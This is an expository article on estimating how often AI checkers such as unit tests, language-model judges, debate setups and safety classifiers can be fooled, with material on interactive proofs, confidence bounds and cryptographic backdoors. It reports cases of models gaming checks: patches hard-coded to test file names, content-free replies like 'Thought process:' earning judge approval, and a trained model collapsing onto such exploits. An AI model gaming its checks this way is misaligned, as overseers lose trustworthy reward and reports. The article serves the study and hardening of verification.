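# Estimating how often an AI checker can be fooled from a limited adversarial search

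## What it means for a checker to be sound

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects an AI system's output. Research papers often call it a "verifier". Developers use checkers to decide which answers earn a reward in training, which code goes into a product and which replies reach a user, so a checker's mistakes affect whatever depends on it. Some mistakes are accidents, but others happen because a person, or a model in training, has searched for a bad output that the checker accepts. This kind of search makes checkers hard to evaluate, because developers can test only some of the possible attackers and have to argue from those results about the rest.

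### Four checkers

The most familiar checker is a suite of unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. When a model writes a patch for a reported bug, the patch counts as correct if it passes all the tests. But the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. One patch for the web framework Django set the required variables only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

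When no test can check a response, developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many such judges say yes to a response containing only a colon or the words "Thought process:". They discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only short openers like these, which the judge kept rewarding.

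Debate adds an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which a proposer gives an answer, a critic agrees or objects, the two argue, and a weaker model rules on whether the proposer's answer is correct. The checker here is the whole arrangement, including the critic.

A classifier can also monitor exchanges between users and an assistant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that does this and blocks exchanges that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For this kind of checker, "wrong" means harmful, so an accurate answer to a dangerous question is among the worst things it could accept.

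### Completeness and soundness

The terms for judging checkers come from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but honest verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions for yes-or-no questions. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when the true answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the true answer is no.

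Testing completeness requires one cooperative prover, which the developer usually already has because it is the model that will be answering the questions. Soundness, however, has to hold for all provers, including ones that don't exist yet.

A checker needs both soundness and completeness, because either one alone is trivial to get. A checker that rejects everything, for example, is perfectly sound. Something close to this happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that trained a model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. In early runs, which had no length limit on critiques, the critic learned to write long ones, which the judge favoured. It won on almost every problem, so right answers lost along with wrong ones. A word limit on the critiques restored the balance. Guards face the same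 tension, and ordinary users suffer when a guard rejects too much. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas the previous generation had refused 0.38%. This is good news about completeness but isn't evidence about soundness.

Neither property is meaningful without ground truth, an independent judgement of whether an output is correct. Rajan compared every passing patch with the "gold" patch, the project's real fix. Claude Sonnet 4, the first attacker, had found passing patches for 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of them the supposed exploit was the real fix. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, where the tests had accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold one. The difference showed up on an input mentioned in the bug report for only four of the 11. Counting only those four as wrong would lower the rate to 8.2%.

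### False-acceptance rate and soundness error

Let *a* stand for an attacker, meaning any source of outputs that the checker might have to judge: a person, a model with a particular prompt, even a fixed string. The false-acceptance rate under that attacker is

*f(a)* = the probability that the checker accepts, given that *a*'s output is wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checkers in training, calls the same quantity the false-positive rate. It also uses a false-negative rate for correct outputs that the checker rejects.

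The condition "given that the output is wrong" can change the error rate a good deal. Elasky and colleagues report errors as a share of all verdicts. With one pair of models on programming problems, the judge wrongly endorsed the proposer in 16.0% of cases when the proposer argued alone and in 8.7% when a critic took part. But only about 26% of the proposer's answers were wrong, and dividing by that share gives false-acceptance rates of roughly 61% and 33%. The critic still helped a lot, but even with the critic, the judge accepted about a third of the wrong answers, far more than the 8.7% figure suggests.

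The *a* in *f(a)* matters even more. Zhao and colleagues tried ten content-free responses on each judge. On one set of questions, GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted a lone comma 0.3% of the time and "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time, and the average over all ten responses was 10.4%. All three figures are correct for the same judge and the same questions.

A false-acceptance rate depends on what produces the answers, even when that source isn't hostile, so the rate is incomplete unless the source is named. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that AI checkers reject fewer wrong answers as the model producing them gets stronger, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of those results, the share of wrong answers rejected falls from 68% to 17%, so false acceptance rises from 32% to 83%. Kenton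 and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model against a frozen judge. The judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, but they stayed accurate for much longer when a critic was included.

The soundness error removes the dependence on one attacker by taking the worst:

*S(A)* = the maximum of *f(a)* over all attackers *a* in the class *A*.

The attacker class *A* is the set of attackers that a claim covers, defined by their skill, knowledge of the checker, access to it and budget. If the class is infinite, there may be no single worst attacker, and the maximum becomes a least upper bound. Classical theory allows any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a study from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) limited the class to dishonest provers from the same model family as the honest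 one, reasoning that a checker only has to withstand the kind of model whose answers it will see. That is sensible for a checker inside a training pipeline but would be reckless for one that faces the public.

Enlarging the class can only raise the soundness error or leave it unchanged. When Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for breaking an intermediate version of their guard, no participant found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Both findings can be true because the bounty result applied only to the people who took part.

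### Averages, worst tasks and repeated attempts

Two more choices hide inside *f(a)*, and papers don't always spell them out.

As defined above, *f(a)* averages over all the tasks in a collection, while soundness in the classical sense must hold for every task separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the stricter, classical definition, and its theorem bounds the chance of accepting each false claim. The paper also reports an experiment that shows how much the two definitions can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, decided whether to accept it. With the more cunning of two sets of instructions, Sonnet got 18 wrong answers accepted (9.1%). But each question was run only once, so the result can't distinguish a checker that has a 9%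 chance of failing on any question from one that always fails on 18 particular questions and never on the other 180. An attacker who can't choose the question would do equally well in either case, but one who can choose would succeed every time against the second checker.

Which reading of soundness to use depends on who picks the task. In training, the developer picks the tasks, so an average fairly describes how much false reward the model will collect, at least at the start. When the checker is used as a guard, an attacker picks the question, so the average can understate how often the checker will be fooled.

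The other choice is whether to measure the success rate per attempt or the probability of at least one success within a budget of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same bad patch to the same deterministic tests a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once, and an attacker who learns from each failure can have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives.

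Rajan's numbers show a small gap between how often a checker fails and how often an attacker can beat it. Of Sonnet 4's 127 patches, 18 passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix, about one in seven. The attacker could propose up to three patches per task, and it beat the tests on more than one task in five. The gap is much larger with human attackers. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in an older guard across 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. Four of the 13 worked on every target question, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find one of these four. The low rate per query therefore makes the guard look safer than it was against a persistent attacker.

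### What a limited search can and cannot bound

Suppose testers measure *f(a)* for a few attackers from the class *A*. The soundness error *S(A)* is the maximum of *f(a)* over the whole class, so the highest rate among the tested attackers is a lower bound on *S(A)*, with no assumption about the attackers left out. Each measured rate is an estimate from a finite sample, and a confidence bound can account for the sampling error. If testers try fifty attackers and report only the best result, that result is probably inflated by luck, so they should measure that attacker again on fresh tasks.

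However many attackers have failed, the next one may succeed, so an upper bound on *S(A)* requires a premise that links the attackers tried to those not tried. A soundness proof establishes this link mathematically, under its own assumptions. Without such a proof, the link has to come from a claim about the world, for example that real attackers will be no more skilled than the ones the developer hired.

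A success rate can be stable across repeated searches without being an upper bound on how often a checker can be fooled. When Rajan switched to a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran it three times from scratch, it beat the tests on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, an average of just under 58%. But the three runs did not beat the same tasks. Together they covered 35 of the 49, or 71%, and a fourth run might well have added more. Repeating the search showed what one run of this attacker achieves, but not the most it could achieve over many runs. Rajan concludes that such a rate describes the tests and the attacker together.

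A search that finds no false acceptances can mislead even more. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a checker for AI workflows that runs the work again and measures how far apart the two outputs are in meaning. The checker rejected every cheat that swapped in the answer to a different question. But it accepted 26 of 29 cheats that answered the right question confidently and wrongly, including one that reversed the order of two Civil War battles. The distance measure detects whether two texts are about the same subject, and a false account of the battles shares its subject with a true one. More sampling didn't help. At the largest sample size for which the paper gives a figure, 27 of 29 got through. A developer who had tested only the first kind of cheat would have found no false acceptances, even though the checker was nearly useless against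 the second kind.

Kirchner and colleagues trained several dishonest provers against their checkers and found that the later checkers took longer to fool, but they concede that there is no simple way to test against all the dishonest provers in the model family. Their results give a useful ranking of checkers by how hard each one was to break, but not an upper bound on how often a checker can be fooled.

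### A toy case

Suppose a question has a million possible wrong answers, and a checker rejects 999,990 of them and accepts the other ten.

| Attacker | *f(a)* | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks wrong answers at random | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| Knows 1,000 answers that include all ten, and picks among them at random | 1% | 100 |
| Knows one accepted answer | 100% | 1 |

The checker is the same in all three rows. Its soundness error is 0.001% if the class contains only the random attacker and 100% if it includes anyone who knows one of the ten.

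Suppose a developer tests this checker on 10,000 random wrong answers. The chance that it accepts none of them is about 90%. The developer could then correctly say that a random attacker will seldom succeed, but would have learned nothing about the attacker in the bottom row. Ten times as much testing would mostly give a more precise estimate of the random attacker's success rate. If the checker did accept one of the 10,000 answers, the developer could easily misread this as a success rate of 0.01%, even though an attacker could submit that same answer and succeed every time.

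Attackers can also move between rows as they learn. A random attacker who finds an answer that fools the checker becomes an informed one, and so does anyone who sees that answer posted online. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the model's outputs after training were "Thought Process:". The model had happened on an answer the checker accepted, and the reward reinforced it. Across the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the harm done by a checker's errors depended less on how often they occurred than on whether the model could find and reproduce them.

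To interpret a checker's failure rate, a reader needs to know which attackers it covers, what unit and tasks it is measured over, and which premise justifies applying it to deployment. Zhang and colleagues' 9.1% covers one model following one set of instructions, and it counts single runs, averaged over 198 questions. They offer no premise for applying it to deployment. They write that their rates cover two specified strategies, not every prover that might adapt to the checker, and they decline to treat those rates as an estimate of the bound their theorem needs.

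## What proofs establish about attackers nobody has tried

A developer can sometimes get an upper bound on a checker's soundness error from a theorem instead of a search. Most of these theorems come from the study of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Such a theorem bounds the chance that a weak verifier accepts a false claim after questioning a powerful prover, whatever the prover does.

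### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

A textbook example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier may have no quick way to check this alone, so it secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles the labels, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same graph with different labels, the shuffled copy gives no clue about the coin flip, so every prover has a one-half chance of guessing right.

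This argument covers all provers because it doesn't depend on how the prover chooses its answer. The prover can even know the verifier's whole procedure, as long as it can't see the coin flip. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the classical definition of soundness, in which the attacker class contains every possible prover. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a verifier running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can use interactive proofs to check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

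### Why repetition works for proofs but not for judges

A soundness error of one half is too high to be useful, but the verifier can repeat the test with a new coin flip each time and accept only if the prover is right in every round. A prover with a false claim then succeeds with probability (1/2)^*k* after *k* rounds. That is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds, one in a million after 20 and one in a trillion after 40. Learning from earlier rounds doesn't help the prover, because the bound of one half holds for each new round whatever happened before it.

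The same arithmetic may not hold for an AI judge, because each run samples the same model and can repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, and a developer runs it three times and requires three acceptances. If every wrong answer had an independent 10% chance of being accepted each time, the false-acceptance rate would fall to 0.1%. But if the judge always accepts the same tenth of wrong answers, the rate stays at 10%. In the graph test, by contrast, the coin flip doesn't depend on the prover's claim, so no false claim is easier to defend than another.

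Hammond and Adam-Day looked for such persistent errors in their own trained verifiers by running each test item ten times and recording how often the verifier was wrong in all ten runs. Repetition can't fix those cases. Using several different judges helps less than their number suggests, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. If each judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, nine independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer only once in a billion cases, whereas two would do so once in a hundred.

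People also fall short of the ideal verifier. Zhang and colleagues note that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, and that their earlier theorem about people questioning language models assumed both an idealised verifier and independent rounds. A tired reviewer can violate both assumptions by missing the same error in two rounds.

### Provers with limited computing power

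Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines an argument system as one that has to be sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. False proofs that the verifier would accept may exist, but finding one should take more computation than any realistic attacker has. Similarly, a forged digital signature exists for every message, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility.

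Computational soundness depends on the assumption that some problem is hard, and that assumption could turn out to be false. The bibliography of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lists an October 2026 preprint by Anthropic's model Claude, titled *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An algorithm that fast would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, which theorists have often used to argue that other problems are hard. Signatures could still be secure, because an algorithm can contradict that hypothesis and still be far too slow to forge one. But a claim of computational soundness should name the assumption it depends on, so that people know to withdraw the claim if the assumption fails.

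### A proved verifier with a trained prover

The simplest way to bring these guarantees to AI is to train only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model gives its answer and two integers as proof. For 12 and 42, the answer is 6 and the proof is −3 and 1, because 12 × (−3) + 42 × 1 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both inputs and that the sum is right. Any common divisor of 12 and 42 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6.

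A wrong answer has no valid proof. If the model answers 3, its proof would need integers *a* and *b* with 12*a* + 42*b* = 3, but the left side is always a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero for every input and every prover.

Amit and colleagues had to measure how often their model could prove its right answers. On 1,000 new pairs of numbers, a model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. Including intermediate steps in the training examples raised the rate of proved answers to 96%. When this model fails to prove an answer, the verifier rejects it and the user can try again, which is much safer than the verifier accepting a wrong answer.

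The drawback is that somebody has to write a verifier for each task and prove it sound, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Amit and colleagues also trained their model by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its output, and they note that this method has since become common for large language models. But developers often use it with unit tests or AI judges, which nobody has proved sound.

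### When the verifier is learned too

A neural network's decision rule is spread over a huge number of weights, so nobody can analyse it as they would a short algorithm. Researchers have instead studied the game in which the verifier learns, and proved that if training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, the resulting verifier is sound.

Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of such a game. In all of them, the verifier tries to give the right answer, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the right answer is. The versions differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can commit to the right answer for that problem and learn nothing about checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information.

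When the verifier commits first and the problem appears afterwards, reaching an equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. The proof assumes that the verifier could, in principle, adopt some sound protocol. An unsound verifier can't be at equilibrium because it would do better by switching to that protocol, since the prover would then respond with correct proofs wherever they exist.

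The theorem doesn't show that training will find this equilibrium. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues used a simpler training method meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A verifier that ignores the prover can satisfy that condition, so they tested soundness by freezing the trained verifier and strengthening the attack. In an image-search task, the verifier still rejected about 99% of false claims under the strongest attack. They acknowledge that it might accept other false proofs that are hard to find.

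Hammond and Adam-Day found that the theorem holds only under restrictions on the players' strategies, including that the prover never makes random choices. They proved that without those restrictions, an equilibrium can be unsound and a sound protocol may not be an equilibrium. They proposed a different game that penalises each player for its worst result instead of its average one. The worst result is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose the input. In the new game, a protocol is complete and sound, within stated error limits, exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first.

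A developer can't calculate the worst result over all inputs from a finite dataset. Hammond and Adam-Day show that training on average results is enough only under extra conditions, which don't always hold. In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini learned to check Python programs with help from GPT-4o, but they did not use the more advanced methods that their theory calls for. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They warn readers not to take this improvement, measured on test problems, as a guarantee of safety.

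### Merlin, Morgana and the strength of the tester

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) avoid needing an equilibrium by making an assumption about the attacker's strength. Their verifier, Arthur, has to classify an image from a few pixels that someone else selects. Merlin selects pixels to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects pixels to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the pixels, and he can answer "don't know".

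Their theorem is about whether Merlin's pixels are real evidence of the image's class. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code in which, say, a patch of sky stands for "island" even though sky is just as common in pictures of boats. Morgana can exploit this by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat. If she rarely succeeds, that suggests Merlin's choices indicate the class.

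The inference is only as good as Morgana. For small datasets she can try everything: choosing seven columns out of 14 in a table of census data gives just 3,432 possibilities. For images, Wäldchen and colleagues use her relative success rate, α. This is the rate at which she convinces Arthur of the wrong class divided by the rate at which Merlin convinces him of the right one, counting only images that contain something Merlin could have used. For two equally common classes, their bound is

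*precision* ≥ 1 − *c* − (κ*s*/α) / (1 − *c* + κ*s*/α).

Precision is the average probability that another image with the same selected pixels belongs to the same class, *c* is the share of images on which Arthur fails with Merlin's help, and *s* is the share on which Morgana fools him. A large κ allows for data in which some features are spread across many images of one class but packed together in a few images of the other. Merlin can then use these features as a code, while Morgana can exploit it only in those few images.

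Suppose *c* and *s* are both 1% and κ is 1. If Morgana is as successful as Merlin (α = 1), precision is at least 98%. If she is a tenth as successful, the bound falls to about 90%. At a hundredth, it falls to about 49%, which is not useful because guessing between two classes already gives 50%. Morgana fooled Arthur on 1% of images in all three cases, so a low success rate for the attacker is good evidence only if the attacker was competent.

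Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high when Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They can't yet confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, although their bound stayed below the measured precision in tests on handwritten digits. They suggest that an auditor could check a company's hiring model with a Morgana, but only if it is as capable as the company's Merlin. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the method, also relies on Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, because finding the best possible Morgana isn't feasible for high-dimensional data.

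| Work | Verifier | What the theorem establishes | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues | Handwritten | Soundness against every prover | How often the model can prove its answers |
| Anil and colleagues | Trained | Soundness at equilibrium, in some versions of the game | Soundness against strengthened provers |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Trained | Soundness at equilibrium, in a worst-case game | Accuracy and repeated errors on test problems |
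| Wäldchen and colleagues | Trained | Informative features, if soundness is high and Morgana is strong enough | Soundness against particular Morganas |

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

All these games assume that the developer controls the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

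One way to build this backdoor is with digital signatures. A secret key creates signatures, and a public key lets anyone check them. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, treating one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Any input on which the two classifiers disagree must therefore contain a valid signature, so finding one without the secret key means forging a signature.

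The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a trainer can add such a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and no efficient test that only queries the classifier can detect it. Someone who inspected the network's internals might notice the signature check, but they still couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

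A second theorem shows that, in a simple type of network based on random features, a trainer can hide a backdoor without leaving even that clue. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

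Suppose there are two checkers, one clean and one with the signature backdoor. Any efficient search without the key will, with overwhelming probability, give the same results on both, even though the keyholder can fool the backdoored one every time. Finding no false acceptances therefore gives essentially no evidence about which checker the developer has, and running more searches won't change that unless the total computation becomes unrealistic.

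The theorems show that such flaws can exist and that a malicious trainer could plant one, but they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces them. A search may still be very good at finding weaknesses that nobody has hidden with cryptography.

Not every attacker can plant a backdoor this well hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Such an attacker relies on the training process to learn the secret trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install. In experiments on four language models, both sides could learn a simple secret rule, but neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

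Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule from known examples, so it offers little to a tester who has never seen the trigger. It also doesn't apply to trainers who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, as they do in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors.

Since searching can't rule out these backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require finding them. A customer could demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, as long as the customer also controls or checks the random numbers. The customer could also average the classifier's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input, which removes the effect of small changes. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and too much averaging makes the classifier less accurate. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because a trainer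 can build a network that ordinary gradient-based updates leave unchanged.

### Does an attacker without the key matter?

A backdoor that testers can't find is also one that most attackers can't find, so the signature backdoor hardly affects a soundness claim that covers only efficient attackers without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger property, which they call non-replicability, meaning that even an attacker who has seen many triggering inputs can't use them to make a new one. The checker can therefore be completely unsound against the company that trained it even when it is sound against the general public.

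That claim may be acceptable, but only if the developer can justify leaving the keyholder out of the attacker class. The key might leak, or its owner might sell altered inputs to people who never see the key, as the company in the loan example could. The reply is also much weaker for the lattice-based backdoor, which adds the same secret pattern to every input. Someone who obtains an altered input and its original can subtract to recover the pattern, then add it to any other input.

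No theorem supports the reply for ordinary flaws. Cryptography makes forging a signature infeasible for anyone without the key, but nothing similar ensures that a strange phrase that fools an AI judge is equally hard for everyone to find. A real attacker may have more time than the testers, know a different trick or be lucky. There may also be thousands of attackers, and only one has to succeed. For these flaws, the developer still needs a premise that links the testers to the attackers they stand in for.

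### Gaps between the theorem and the deployed system

Even a correct proof can fail to rule out an attack if it proves the wrong statement. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, has a core program that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what the user meant. For example, if someone accidentally writes a theorem with contradictory conditions, a prover can produce a proof that Lean accepts without solving the intended problem, because anything follows from a contradiction.

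This happens in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine, across five formal-proof benchmarks. Some statements were trivially true and inflated models' scores, while others were impossible to prove and lowered them. Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though the proof checker it used was sound.

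The other gap is between the mathematical model of a system and the program that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied tools that try to prove that a neural network gives the same label to every input near a chosen one. The best of these tools are sound for a network that computes with exact real numbers. But computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common number format with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next.

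Szász and colleagues proved that a standard verification method, which tracks the range of possible values through the network, can miss the true output if it assumes one order of operations and the hardware uses another. They then built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and found that every verification tool they tested was vulnerable. Such a network can be safe in the exact model that the tool analyses and still misclassify most inputs on the attacker's chosen hardware.

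The range-tracking method becomes sound again if the order of operations is fixed and the tool uses that order. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as another possible solution. A search for bad inputs can avoid the problem by running on the deployed network itself, but it gives no proof.

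## Testing on a random sample of wrong answers

Most checkers have no soundness proof, so developers test them instead. The simplest way is to collect answers from some source, keep the wrong ones, run the checker on a random sample of them and count how many it accepts. Developers can then use elementary statistics to calculate an upper bound on the false-acceptance rate *f* for that source.

### When the checker accepts none

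Suppose the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all *n* of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

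If a checker rejects all 520 wrong answers in a sample, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. The result doesn't rule out a checker that accepts wrong answers at that rate, and an attacker who made 1,000 independent tries against such a checker would have about a 99.7% chance of at least one success.

The 95% means that if many developers used this method, no more than one in 20 would calculate a bound below their checker's true rate. That holds only if they choose the sample in advance and test on it once. A developer who repairs the checker after each false acceptance and reruns the same sample will eventually get no false acceptances, whatever the checker's rate on new answers.

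### When it accepts some

The exact interval for *k* acceptances out of *n*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, applies the same reasoning at both ends. Its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer acceptances would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ (*i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *f*^*i* (1 − *f*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.025,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The lower end is the rate at which *k* or more acceptances would have a probability of 2.5%.

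*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to a result that Anthropic published for its 2023 model Claude 2. Four of 328 test prompts drew a harmful response, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Very small samples give almost useless bounds. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, took simple Python problems with about three tests each and used roughly a hundred extra tests per problem to see which passing programs were wrong. On one problem, four of a model's 16 sampled programs passed the original tests, and all four passed the extra ones. The exact confidence interval for the share of passing programs that were wrong still ran up to 60%. After Zhang trained the model on the original tests, more than half of its passing programs for that problem failed the extra ones.

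### Sample sizes and eight public test suites

Solving the formula for the sample size gives the number of wrong answers a developer must test to rule out a given rate, provided the checker accepts none of them. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research arm, compared these numbers with the sizes of eight public suites that developers use to test the safety of language models. Most of the suites count a model's harmful responses, but the same arithmetic applies to a guard that blocks them. The table includes AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, and the largest suite in the audit, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench.

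| Rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Compared with AdvBench | Compared with SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.6 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 58 times | 14 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 576 times | 143 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5,761 times | 1,427 times |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1%. The exception is XSTest, which uses 250 safe prompts to measure excessive refusal rather than harmful output. SafetyBench also fits the list poorly, because it consists of multiple-choice questions. None of the eight is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails at that rate would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

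Kaur writes in the abstract that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms, but the size of the gap depends on how rare the harm is. For a harm that occurs 1 time in 10,000, the largest suite is 14 times too small. The gap reaches three orders of magnitude only at around one in a million. Nobody has good estimates of the real rates for the most dangerous categories, and Kaur assumes rates instead of measuring them.

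The sample sizes in the table are also minimums. At these sizes, a checker with half the false-acceptance rate that the developer wants to rule out has only a 22% chance of producing no false acceptances. Allowing for one false acceptance takes about 58% more trials. Comparing two systems takes even larger samples. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per system.

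For a checker that judges correctness, each trial has to be a wrong answer, and strong models don't produce many. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 29,956 wrong answers means determining whether roughly 600,000 outputs are correct.

### Related test items

The formula assumes independent trials, but authors often write test prompts by filling in a few templates, and a checker that fails on one version will probably fail on others. The usual correction divides the sample size by a "design effect":

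*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 274, which is no longer enough to rule out a 1% rate.

This correction is approximate, and Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. In this example, the simple correction raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%, while the beta-binomial model raises it to about 0.8%. If the ten versions of each template always passed or failed together, the developer would effectively have only 52 observations, and the bound would be 5.6%.

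Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small model answer each of about 25,000 maths problems eight times and scored the answers with simple rule-based checkers. The checkers' errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers to one problem carry about as much information as 1.7 independent answers.

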